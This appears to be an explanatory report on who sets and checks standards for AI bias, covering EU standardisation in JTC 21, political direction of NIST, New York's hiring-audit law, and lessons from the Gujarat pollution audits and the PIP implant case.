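Researchers have established ways to reduce bias in software that sorts people into categories, such as rebalancing the training data or correcting the results afterwards. Bias is harder to reduce in language models because they produce text. Suppose a new version of the screening tool picks men and women at the same rate but tends to describe the men as "decisive" and the women as "helpful". Comparing selection rates would not reveal this difference. Developers also update these models often, and other companies build products on them, so one model's bias can spread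 to many uses.

The paper proposes that standards bodies deal with well-understood, "trailing-edge" issues, mainly by setting standards for processes and management. Newer organisations would deal with "leading-edge" issues, such as how to test the latest models, and would write detailed specifications to go with the standards. The paper's candidates for this role include government AI safety institutes and MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks. For example, an ISO standard could require a company to test for bias before every release, and MLCommons could supply the test and revise it every few months.

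Roberts and Ziosi also considered speeding up the standards bodies, but concluded that this could weaken the careful procedures that give them their reputation. Even their faster procedures would be slow compared with the development of AI.

This division of labour makes sense for accuracy and safety. A standard can require evidence that a driverless car detects pedestrians at night, while a laboratory keeps improving the test. The division works less well for fairness, because moral disputes can remain after the technical questions are settled. Engineers have known for years how to measure bias in a hiring tool, but the main fairness metrics conflict and people still disagree about which matters most. Giving newer questions to a consortium doesn't resolve that disagreement. If the consortium's members are AI companies, they will again be helping to write the test for their own products.

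### The alternatives

The table compares the main options for deciding what counts as good enough.

| Who decides | Example | When companies learn the rule | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body | JTC 21's draft on bias | Before sale, if the standard is ready | A committee, by consensus |
| Regulator | The 1978 US hiring guidelines | Before use | Agencies under an elected government |
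| Courts | Dutch rulings on childcare benefit | After somebody sues | The courts themselves, or legislators |
| Licensed private regulators | California's new auditors, in part | Before sale | The licensed body, within the government's conditions |
| Nobody | Most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements so far | When a dispute arises | The provider, until a court or regulator objects |

A regulator is a better choice than a standards body for setting limits on unfairness, because it can enforce what it writes and voters have some influence over it. But regulators can go too long without updating a rule. The American agencies wrote the 1978 guidelines for paper-and-pencil tests, and Cofone says that neither the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission nor Congress has produced an equivalent for AI. On accuracy and safety, a regulator usually needs outside expertise, so it can set the limit itself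 and adopt a standards body's method of measurement. The European Commission could do something similar through common specifications.

Courts can consider circumstances that no committee foresaw, which suits disputes about discrimination. But they have to wait for somebody to sue, and they can repeat a mistake for years. From 2011 until October 2019, the Raad van State, the highest administrative court in the Netherlands, approved the tax authority's "all or nothing" approach, under which a small mistake could cost parents their whole childcare benefit (Advocatie, *Raad van State biedt excuses aan voor te strenge lijn in toeslagenaffaire*). The chairman of its administrative law division, van Ettekoven, accepted in *Tussen wet en recht* (2021) that the court could have helped to correct the system sooner. The court apologised to the parents later that year (DutchNews, *Highest Dutch court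 apologises to childcare benefit scandal victims*, 2021).

A lawsuit comes too late to prevent the first accident, though the threat of damages gives companies a reason to take care. Courts may also rely on standards. Mueller and Yoo note that a company accused of negligence can cite its compliance with an accepted standard as evidence, though not proof, that it acted reasonably.

Under a system of licensed private regulators, the government would decide what results it wanted and license private organisations to write and enforce the detailed rules. Companies would choose their regulator. California's independent verification organisations, which propose their own test methods, are a step towards this system, but companies don't have to hire them. Competition between private regulators could produce better tests of accuracy and safety, or it could reward whoever offers the easiest test.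 Mueller and Yoo discuss the same risk for competing standards bodies. The government would still have to decide what result it wanted on fairness.

Without a specification, companies are free to experiment. Mueller and Yoo warn that a premature standard can give only an illusion of safety, so waiting may be sensible for a new kind of AI. Waiting is harder to defend for hiring tools and fraud detectors, which already affect people's jobs and incomes while providers decide what counts as acceptable.

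A government can also stop using a system until there is a good enough way to check it. In May 2026, a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

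## Who decides what goes into a standard?

Setting a limit on unequal results requires deciding whose complaint counts for more. Davis and Schmidt note that EU legislators left such questions to standards bodies. Critics object that the committee responsible is private, holds closed meetings and includes companies that will have to follow its rules. The problem in the United States is different because its main standards agency is part of the government, which has steered it away from addressing fairness since 2025.

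The EU had used harmonised standards for decades before the AI Act, but for health and safety rather than fundamental rights. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes Natalia Giorgi of the trade union confederation ETUC: "how can you technically translate human rights into standards?" In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission accepts that this may look like a new challenge. It says it therefore told CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights, and that it follows the work much more closely than usual.

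### Seats and votes in JTC 21

Experts in JTC 21's five working groups write the drafts and try to reach consensus on them. National delegations make the strategic decisions at plenary meetings. Each national standards body then votes on the drafts, after agreeing a position in a "mirror committee" of companies and other interested parties from its country.

| Who | Part in the drafting | Vote on the draft |
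|---|---|---|
| Experts from companies, universities and other organisations | Write and comment | None of their own, but they help to form their country's position |
| Four EU-funded groups for consumers, workers, small firms and the environment | Comment, and can lead working groups | None |
| European Commission officials | Attend and advise | None |
| National standards bodies | Appoint the experts | Yes |

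Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux*, describe the Commission's concern that some multinationals had acquired more votes in ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, than the bodies that represent all stakeholders. Under a 2022 law, only the national bodies can now make decisions on standards that the Commission has requested.

Countries can vote down a draft standard. The draft on quality management failed its first vote in January 2026. Too few countries voted in favour, and it also fell short on a second count that weights countries by population, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The committee had to work through 1,288 comments. This is presumably why the draft still needed a final vote when other drafts could skip theirs.

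Large companies have several ways to influence these votes. A company with offices in many countries can join the standards body in each of them. One participant told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to "all have the same line manager". On the French mirror committee, industry has more than half the seats and civil society has 4%. The British committee has two civil society members out of 89. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, though a head of delegation has to present its national body's agreed position.

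Companies can also shape a text long before a vote. Drafting often starts with an open call for contributions, and a company that already has an internal policy on the subject can submit it. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant, says this lets such companies frame the subject. An officer on one national committee estimated that about 20 people follow the work and at most five write.

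But large companies don't always win. One participant described American technology companies pushing hard to use ISO/IEC 42001, the existing management standard, for the AI Act. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead, after an argument that delayed the work by more than a year. The Commission had also judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, so the outcome is stronger evidence of the Commission's power over citation than of civil society's influence on the committee.

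### What it costs to take part

National standards bodies may charge a membership fee, and experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels, but the time required is a bigger burden. Giorgi says taking part in meetings and gathering ETUC's comments is a full-time job. An expert from another non-profit organisation needed nine months just to get access to the documents. Most of the experts who contributed to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) thought the barriers for civil society were prohibitive, including the time required, the complexity of the process and the dominance of industry.

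The EU pays part of the groups' costs, giving an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer group ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental group ECOS, €366,000 to ETUC and €1.65 million to Small Business Standards. The total, about €4.2 million, has to cover every subject on which the groups follow standards, from toys to AI. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that the grants offset most of the groups' costs. Even if that is true, being able to pay for their current work doesn't mean the groups can match a company that sends people to several national committees at once.

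The funded groups have nevertheless gained some influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. ANEC has experts in every working group, and ETUC chairs a task group on inclusiveness. ECOS mostly monitors the AI work.

ECOS, ETUC and Small Business Standards are weaker at the international level, where many European standards begin. Hennessy and Mügge cite a report by an EU advisory forum that found some ISO and IEC committees had refused requests from these groups to take part. In late 2024, more than a third of the documents on JTC 21's list closely resembled ISO/IEC standards. Seven of those ISO/IEC standards had a named editor, and six of the editors worked for companies.

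### Two counts of the members

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members. Their code of conduct forbids participants to use what they learn in meetings to reveal who else attended or who employs them, unless that information is in the official minutes or the person has agreed. Members can read the minutes and the membership list on an internal website, but the list gives only the national body that appointed each expert, not the expert's employer. Consultants don't have to name their clients publicly.

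Outsiders therefore have to rely on two incomplete counts, which seem to contradict each other.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21's own survey |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published January 2025 | Spring 2025 |
| Method | Searches of LinkedIn and other public sources | Questionnaire to members and observers |
| People | 143 found | 146 replies from 195 people eligible |
| Main result | 55% from companies or consultancies | More than half from civil society, public authorities and universities, or independent |

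In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that industry still made up the majority of participants. A year later it told the Ombudsman that the survey showed the opposite, but also said it had no official statistics.

Both counts could be accurate, because they sort people differently. Corporate Europe Observatory found 54 people from companies, 24 from consultancies, 23 from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society, which leaves 29 others. If all 29 were public officials or independent experts, the groups that the Commission adds together would total 65 people, or 45%. Counting seven of the consultants as independent would raise the total to 72, a bare majority. A self-employed consultant might well describe herself as independent in a questionnaire, even if most of her income came from technology companies.

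The result could also have been different if everyone had answered the survey. Suppose 74 of the 146 people who replied, just over half, were from outside industry. The true share of outsiders would be 38% if all 49 people who didn't reply worked for industry, and 63% if none did. ETUC warns in its newsletter that the replies may not be representative.

Corporate Europe Observatory's method has a similar weakness. It found people who advertise their committee work, and consultants have a commercial reason to do so. The group sees no reason to think some kinds of member are more likely than others to mention JTC 21 online, but it couldn't check this without a membership list. The committee's size is also unclear. The survey counted 195 eligible people and the Commission mentions more than 200, while Hennessy and Mügge cite a figure of over 1,000 experts, which may include people who work only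 at national level.

A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. Of the company representatives that Corporate Europe Observatory found, more than half were European and nearly a quarter came from American corporations. That quarter is about 13 people, as many as it found from civil society. The case that American technology companies dominate JTC 21 therefore depends on how active they are and how many national committees they reach, which neither count measured. Publishing each expert's employer would settle the dispute about numbers, and publishing the minutes would help show how active the companies are and how far they reach.

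### When a standard becomes part of the law

The secrecy matters more because of two judgments by the EU's Court of Justice. The first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), concerned a youth centre in Dublin that cracked because of a mineral in the stone beneath it. The builder sued the supplier, and the dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone. The Court ruled that it could interpret the standard, even though a private organisation had written it, because harmonised standards form part of EU law once the Commission has published a reference to them.

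This status gives the Commission duties. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened her inquiry into the AI standards, the Court expects the Commission to subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring" and to verify the result before publishing the reference. The Ombudsman found this hard to reconcile with the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produce or how. The Commission has since accepted responsibility for monitoring and the final check, but still maintains that the technical content is the standards bodies' business.

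The second judgment, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), concerned access to standards. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three of them parts of EN 71, the toy standard. The Commission refused because the standards bodies hold the copyright and sell the texts. The Court ruled against the Commission, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

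Under this ruling, anyone should now be able to ask the Commission for EN 18286, which it cited in October 2026. Drafts such as the one on bias are different, in the Commission's view. It reasons as follows:

1. A standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission has cited it.
2. Without that presumption it has no legal effect, so it isn't yet part of EU law.
3. The Court's reason for ordering disclosure therefore doesn't apply to drafts, or to the minutes, agendas and experts' comments behind them.
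4. Disclosing these documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, so the Commission has to refuse unless some other public interest outweighs the harm.

The first three steps are a reasonable reading of the judgment, but the fourth leaves the main issue open. The European Ombudsman's letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), points out that the Court took no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants. A future court could find a different public interest in disclosing them, such as knowing who influenced a rule on discrimination. The committee has already made its choices by the time a standard is part of the law and the public has a right to read it.

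Standards bodies have reason to worry about losing revenue. CEN-CENELEC's *survey on bmi and digital maturity* found that half of the member organisations depended on a single business model for over 40% of their revenue, and warned that demand for free access could make such dependence a problem. This is a better reason to protect the text of a standard, which people pay for, than to hide its authors' names and employers.

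### The Ombudsman's decision

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to make the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents public, and to require consultants to disclose their clients. It proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, which cover conflicts of interest and balanced membership.

The Commission replied that such rules would be unsuitable. Members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. If JTC 21 had the same rule, companies that make AI systems could not take part, and the committee would lose much of its technical knowledge. This is a strong argument against excluding companies, but a committee can require members to disclose their interests without excluding anyone. The Commission's only comment on disclosure was that somebody would have to assess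 its effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, meaning a failure by an institution to act properly. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to involve civil society more. But the Ombudsman encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested several ways to do so.

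The decision counters the charge that the Commission simply hands its work to industry. It doesn't establish that JTC 21 is balanced, or that a standards committee is the right place to settle questions of discrimination. It also can't force a change, because the Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding and the complaint was against the Commission, not CEN and CENELEC.

### How the Commission steers the drafting

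Formally, the Commission has no influence over a standard from the time the standards bodies accept its request until they deliver the finished text. Hennessy and Mügge, political scientists at the University of Amsterdam, found that it has been involved throughout in the case of AI. They studied more than 50 official documents and interviewed ten people, all off the record. They describe a dilemma for the Commission, which needs the committee's expertise but doesn't want to lose control of decisions about rights.

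The European Commission has some legal tools for influencing standards bodies. It can ask legislators to change the rules for these bodies, as it did with the rules on voting, and it can refuse to cite a standard. It left ETSI out of the main request for AI standards. It also provides part of the standards bodies' income.

The Commission also has less formal tools. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the unit that supervises the AI Act. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their scope, level of detail and how they fitted together. The Commission often hires outside consultants to assess harmonised standards, but it decided to assess the AI standards itself. Members of JTC 21 told Hennessy and Mügge that officials had also intervened in working groups when a text conflicted with the Act.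 Hennessy and Mügge treat this claim with caution because it rests on a few confidential accounts.

The most drastic step came in October 2025, when CEN and CENELEC suspended the normal consensus process for six drafts to speed up the late standards. Hennessy and Mügge call this unprecedented and argue that, if the Commission's pressure caused it, the Commission went well beyond its role. The Commission has told the Ombudsman that it urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with the delays, but this doesn't show that it asked for this solution. CEN and CENELEC say that they consulted their institutional partners and the four funded groups first.

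National bodies in Europe and the United States expressed concern about the change. Consensus is the main reason to treat a private committee's text as more than its authors' opinion, so suspending consensus damages the process even if the resulting standards are better. Hennessy and Mügge warn that open interference could undermine the legitimacy of European standards in general.

There is still a case for the Commission's involvement. Unlike the companies on the committee, it answers to the European Parliament, and it helped to keep out a definition of risk that one participant said would have let companies balance human rights against profit. But it is hard to hold officials accountable for their influence on a text when the working group is confidential. If the Commission wants a particular limit on bias, it could propose one openly through common specifications. It told the Ombudsman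 in February 2026 that it had no plans to write any, but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

### Checks on the finished text

Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, and the failed vote on quality management shows that objections can force a committee to revise its work. But commenters must understand a long technical document and send their comments through a national body, so the enquiry is more useful to an equality organisation with a lawyer than to a rejected job applicant.

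The Commission's review could be a stronger safeguard for fairness. Its checklist requires a standard to be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, with reproducible tests that show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. A bias standard that let each provider pick whichever metric made its product look best would have trouble meeting these criteria. But officials have some discretion in applying them. The checklist also calls for requirements on products rather than on the companies that make them, and the Commission has cited EN 18286, which is about how a company manages its work. (The Act itself requires such a management system, which probably explains the exception.)

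After the Commission cites a standard, a national government or the European Parliament can formally object if it believes the standard doesn't fully meet the legal requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. This gives elected politicians a way to challenge a weak bias standard, though they would be asking the Commission to reverse its own decision, and companies could already be relying on the standard.

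All these checks compare a standard's text with the AI Act. The Act doesn't specify how large a difference between groups is acceptable, so a reviewer can reject a standard that ignores discrimination but has little basis for preferring one numerical limit to another.

### Political direction of NIST

NIST is part of the US Commerce Department, so the president's appointees can direct its work. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order under which NIST had written its Generative AI Profile. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent new instructions to outside researchers working with its AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI. The instructions dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST expected of the researchers, and asked them to give priority to "reducing ideological bias". The previous version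 had encouraged work to find and correct models that discriminate by race, gender, age or wealth.

In July 2025 the White House instructed NIST, in *America's AI Action Plan*, to revise its AI Risk Management Framework and "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The plan set no deadline and didn't require NIST to remove fairness altogether. The framework, published in 2023, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including being fair "with harmful bias managed". The instruction more clearly affects the framework's advice that organisations prioritise workforce diversity and inclusion when they look for risks. NIST could delete that advice and keep the advice on measuring bias, but its staff would still know which subjects their superiors disliked.

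Since then, NIST's work on AI has mostly covered capability, security and evaluation methods. The first tasks in its new testing programme and the main categories in its DeepSeek evaluations don't cover how models treat different groups of people, although NIST still publishes face recognition results by sex, age and region of birth. This pattern fits the political instructions, but NIST might have put security first anyway as models became more capable.

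An elected government is entitled to set a public agency's priorities. American voters can at least see who gave the order in the Action Plan, while European voters can't see which company proposed a clause in JTC 21. Political control still makes it harder to present NIST's guidance as neutral expertise, and the guidance could change again after the next election.

Changes at NIST can also affect state law, because the Texas defence refers to the latest version of the Generative AI Profile. The profile currently lists harmful bias as one of 12 risks. If NIST removed that risk, a company could meet this part of the defence without considering bias, and the Texas legislature would not have voted on the change.

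## Do certificates and paid audits catch what independent testers find?

Certificates and paid audits often miss serious faults, and sometimes the auditor finds a fault but the public never hears about it. The evidence on AI is thin, consisting mainly of tests by outside researchers, one city's audit law and a worked example of self-certification. Pollution audits in India and a scandal over breast implants provide clearer evidence, because investigators could compare what a paid checker had reported with what was there.

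### Outsiders test face analysis

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that guess a person's sex from a photograph, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++. The companies offered public demonstrations, so the researchers could test the products without being hired.

Existing test sets consisted mostly of light-skinned people, so the researchers collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers divided the scale into lighter and darker halves. The table shows how often each product got the person's sex wrong.

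| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The test was tiny by NIST's standards, but it included about 270 darker-skinned women, which is plenty to detect gaps this large. However, it was too small to show that any product was close to perfect. Microsoft's software made no mistakes on about 385 lighter-skinned men, but by the 3/*n* rule its true error rate for them could be as high as 0.8%.

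The African photographs were generally of lower quality than the European ones, which could have explained the results. The researchers checked this by looking at South Africa alone, where the photographs were consistent and the members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. They found the same pattern, and all of Microsoft's mistakes there were on darker-skinned women.

NIST had already tested this kind of software, and reported in 2015 that nine algorithms did worse on women than on men. But it used country of origin as a substitute for ethnicity, and none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. The same year, NIST released a set of test photographs chosen to be geographically diverse, but 59.4% of the people in it were lighter-skinned men and 4.4% were darker-skinned women. An honest test with those photographs could have made IBM's software look much better than it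 was. If its error rate for each group had stayed the same, the software would have been wrong about only 5% of the people in that set, instead of 12%.

NIST published its large demographic study of face recognition in 2019, the year after the Gender Shades audit, which the study discusses. Gender Shades had drawn attention to the subject, but NIST had already shown some interest in differences between groups in its earlier work.

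Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The researchers also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. Amazon's product got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong 31.4% of the time, and Kairos's 22.5%.

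This suggests that publicity worked, but it is not a controlled experiment. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos the first time, so they might also have been improving, from a worse start. Companies could also have downloaded the test photographs and adjusted their software to them. NIST avoids this problem by keeping its photographs secret.

### New York's bias audits

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses such software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor check it every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the software.

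The law requires the auditor to use the ratio of selection rates used in the four-fifths rule. The auditor calculates this "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The hiring tool from the earlier example would have a ratio of 0.4 for group B.

An employer could publish that 0.4 and keep using the tool, because the law has no pass mark. But a rejected applicant might use the figure in a discrimination lawsuit, especially since it is far below 0.8.

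#### Few employers posted an audit

In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). Even among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, only 14 had posted an audit.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer has to comply only if it relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different obligations, and an outsider can't tell which of them needs an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample was also mostly employers that hire Cornell students, so it provides little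 evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

In the audits that employers did post, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, violated the rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it.

Those clients had a financial reason to keep quiet. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day adds up to $547,500 a year, but losing a discrimination case can cost much more. Their paid auditors may well have found the problem, but applicants didn't learn about it.

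#### What the audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

The two studies counted different things, so this result is not necessarily much worse than nine ratios out of 386. Suppose 5% of all ratios are below 0.8 and each audit contains 15 ratios. If the low ratios are scattered at random, about 54% of audits will have at least one low ratio.

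The data was the bigger problem. Auditors may combine results from several employers that use the same software, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. They may also use invented data when there isn't enough real data. One audit used scores from a random number generator, which can't show how the software treats applicants.

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Suppose a tool picks 50% of men and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the true selection rate for women would be 30% and the ratio 0.6. If it picked them all, the ratio would be about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.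 They accept that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

Auditors also disagreed about the arithmetic. The law compares every group with the one selected most often, so no impact ratio should be above 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that was. A more detailed standard could prevent that mistake and limit the use of invented data, but it couldn't make employers publish bad results or stop them from deciding that the law doesn't apply to them.

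#### What the metric leaves out

The impact ratio doesn't depend on whether the tool picks the right people. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would have ratios close to 1 if it had enough applicants. So would a tool that picked the best men and the worst women, as long as it picked the same share of each. The company could have its hiring tool audited this way every year without anyone measuring the tool's miss rate.

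For software that gives applicants a score, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this can't reliably detect bias, because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues work for Holistic AI, which sells these audits and so has an interest in the rules, but anyone can check the mathematics.

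The law also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit needn't reveal that a tool rejects older or disabled people. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds that the rules don't specify whether the auditor should examine the software alone or the whole hiring process. A recruiter who ignores the software's recommendations for one group could make the real results much worse than the audited ones.

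#### The city's own checks

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law, relying mainly on complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring software to the city's complaints line, and 75% never reached the department.

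Both reviews checked whether companies had followed the law, not whether their software was fair. But one review found one problem and the other found 17, which shows that even a simple check of documents depends on how carefully the reviewer reads them.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes its enforcement as increasingly aggressive. That change applies across the department, which enforces many other laws, so it doesn't prove that the bias audits have improved.

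### When the factory doesn't choose its auditor

Audits of AI systems seldom show how much their results depend on the auditor's honesty and how much on the difficulty of the job. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat separated the two in audits of factory pollution.

Gujarat requires heavily polluting plants to have an audit every year. Auditors visit three times, measure the pollution and send a report to the plant and the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the rules required auditors to have relevant degrees and to be recertified by the regulator every two years, and they barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who submitted false reports could lose the right to audit.

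Plants paid their auditors about 24,000 rupees on average. At most plants, that was less than it should have cost to take and analyse all the samples, so some auditors were presumably making up readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly assigned half of them to new rules:

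1. The plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the technical agency to a random sample of these plants to compare honesty in both groups.

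Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, which attracted less attention than a suspiciously clean result. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to make such a false report, so the share fell to roughly 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't paying them. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest people.

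The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions among the dirtiest plants. Accurate reports put these plants at the greatest risk, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-randomized evidence that the accuracy payments helped on their own. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

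The conflict of interest is the same for AI. If the maker of the hiring tool hires the auditor and can replace them next year, the auditor has a reason to avoid upsetting the maker. The repeat visits could also work for AI, perhaps more easily than for pollution, because a second laboratory can run the same version of the software on the same applications, whereas a chimney's smoke changes from day to day.

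But Gujarat had numerical limits, so it was clear when a report of compliance was false. If an AI auditor finds an impact ratio of 0.7 and describes it as acceptable for the job in question, a second laboratory would also get 0.7 and have nothing to correct. New York's law specifies a metric but sets no limit. It also lacked Gujarat's penalties in practice, since Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under it when they wrote. Paying auditors differently would make their measurements more trustworthy, but it would not set a standard for acceptable results or make anyone act on them.

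### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. EU law required the company to use a notified body, a kind of outside assessor that the AI Act also requires for some systems. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company.

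TÜV Rheinland examined and approved PIP's quality system and the implant's design documents. Its staff visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, which gave PIP time to hide the industrial silicone. During those ten years, TÜV Rheinland never looked at PIP's business records or had an implant tested. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

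Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or examine business records. The body had to take all the necessary steps only if there was evidence that a product might not meet the requirements. The Court ruled that national law determined when a notified body had to compensate patients.

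Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim. But in another case in 2021, a French appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland maintains that it did its job properly and that PIP deceived it too.

The EU changed its medical device law in 2017 to require notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of their products. The AI Act doesn't require any of a notified body's periodic audits to be unannounced.

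PIP shows how a check of procedures and documents can miss a product that doesn't match them. It can't show how often certificates are wrong, because it is one case and people know about it because certification failed. The same could happen with AI without any intent to deceive. A company might submit one version of its face recognition software for assessment and install another for a customer, or change a match threshold after the assessor has left. One advantage with AI is that a notified body can keep a copy of the software it assessed and compare its answers with those of the installed version, though it would need access to the installed version.

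### An emotion detector passes its own assessment

A company that assesses its own product can pass it without deceiving an outsider. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes a self-assessment of software that guesses whether a face shows anger, fear, calm or surprise. The art installation RIOT originally used such software to change the course of a film according to the viewer's expression. The researchers rebuilt that software and assessed it with a long questionnaire from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation.

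The assessment improved the software. The first version was about 54% accurate, and its training photographs had no information about race, sex or age, so the researchers couldn't compare groups. They added photographs and labels, redesigned the model and raised its accuracy to 68.2%, above the assessment's minimum of 60%.

They also discovered that the first version had barely any confidence in its answers. They measured this partly by entropy, which shows how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible answers:

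H = −Σ *p* ln *p*

With four emotions, entropy is highest, at ln 4 or about 1.39, when each has a probability of 25%. The first version scored 1.38, so it was close to treating all four emotions as equally likely. A report that gave only its accuracy would not have shown this.

In the new version, the software's average confidence rose from 27% to 78.7%, which the researchers counted as an improvement in reliability. But the software was right only 68.2% of the time. If 78.7% is the average for all its answers, its confidence went from too low to too high. An outside tester might have asked for confidence to match accuracy more closely.

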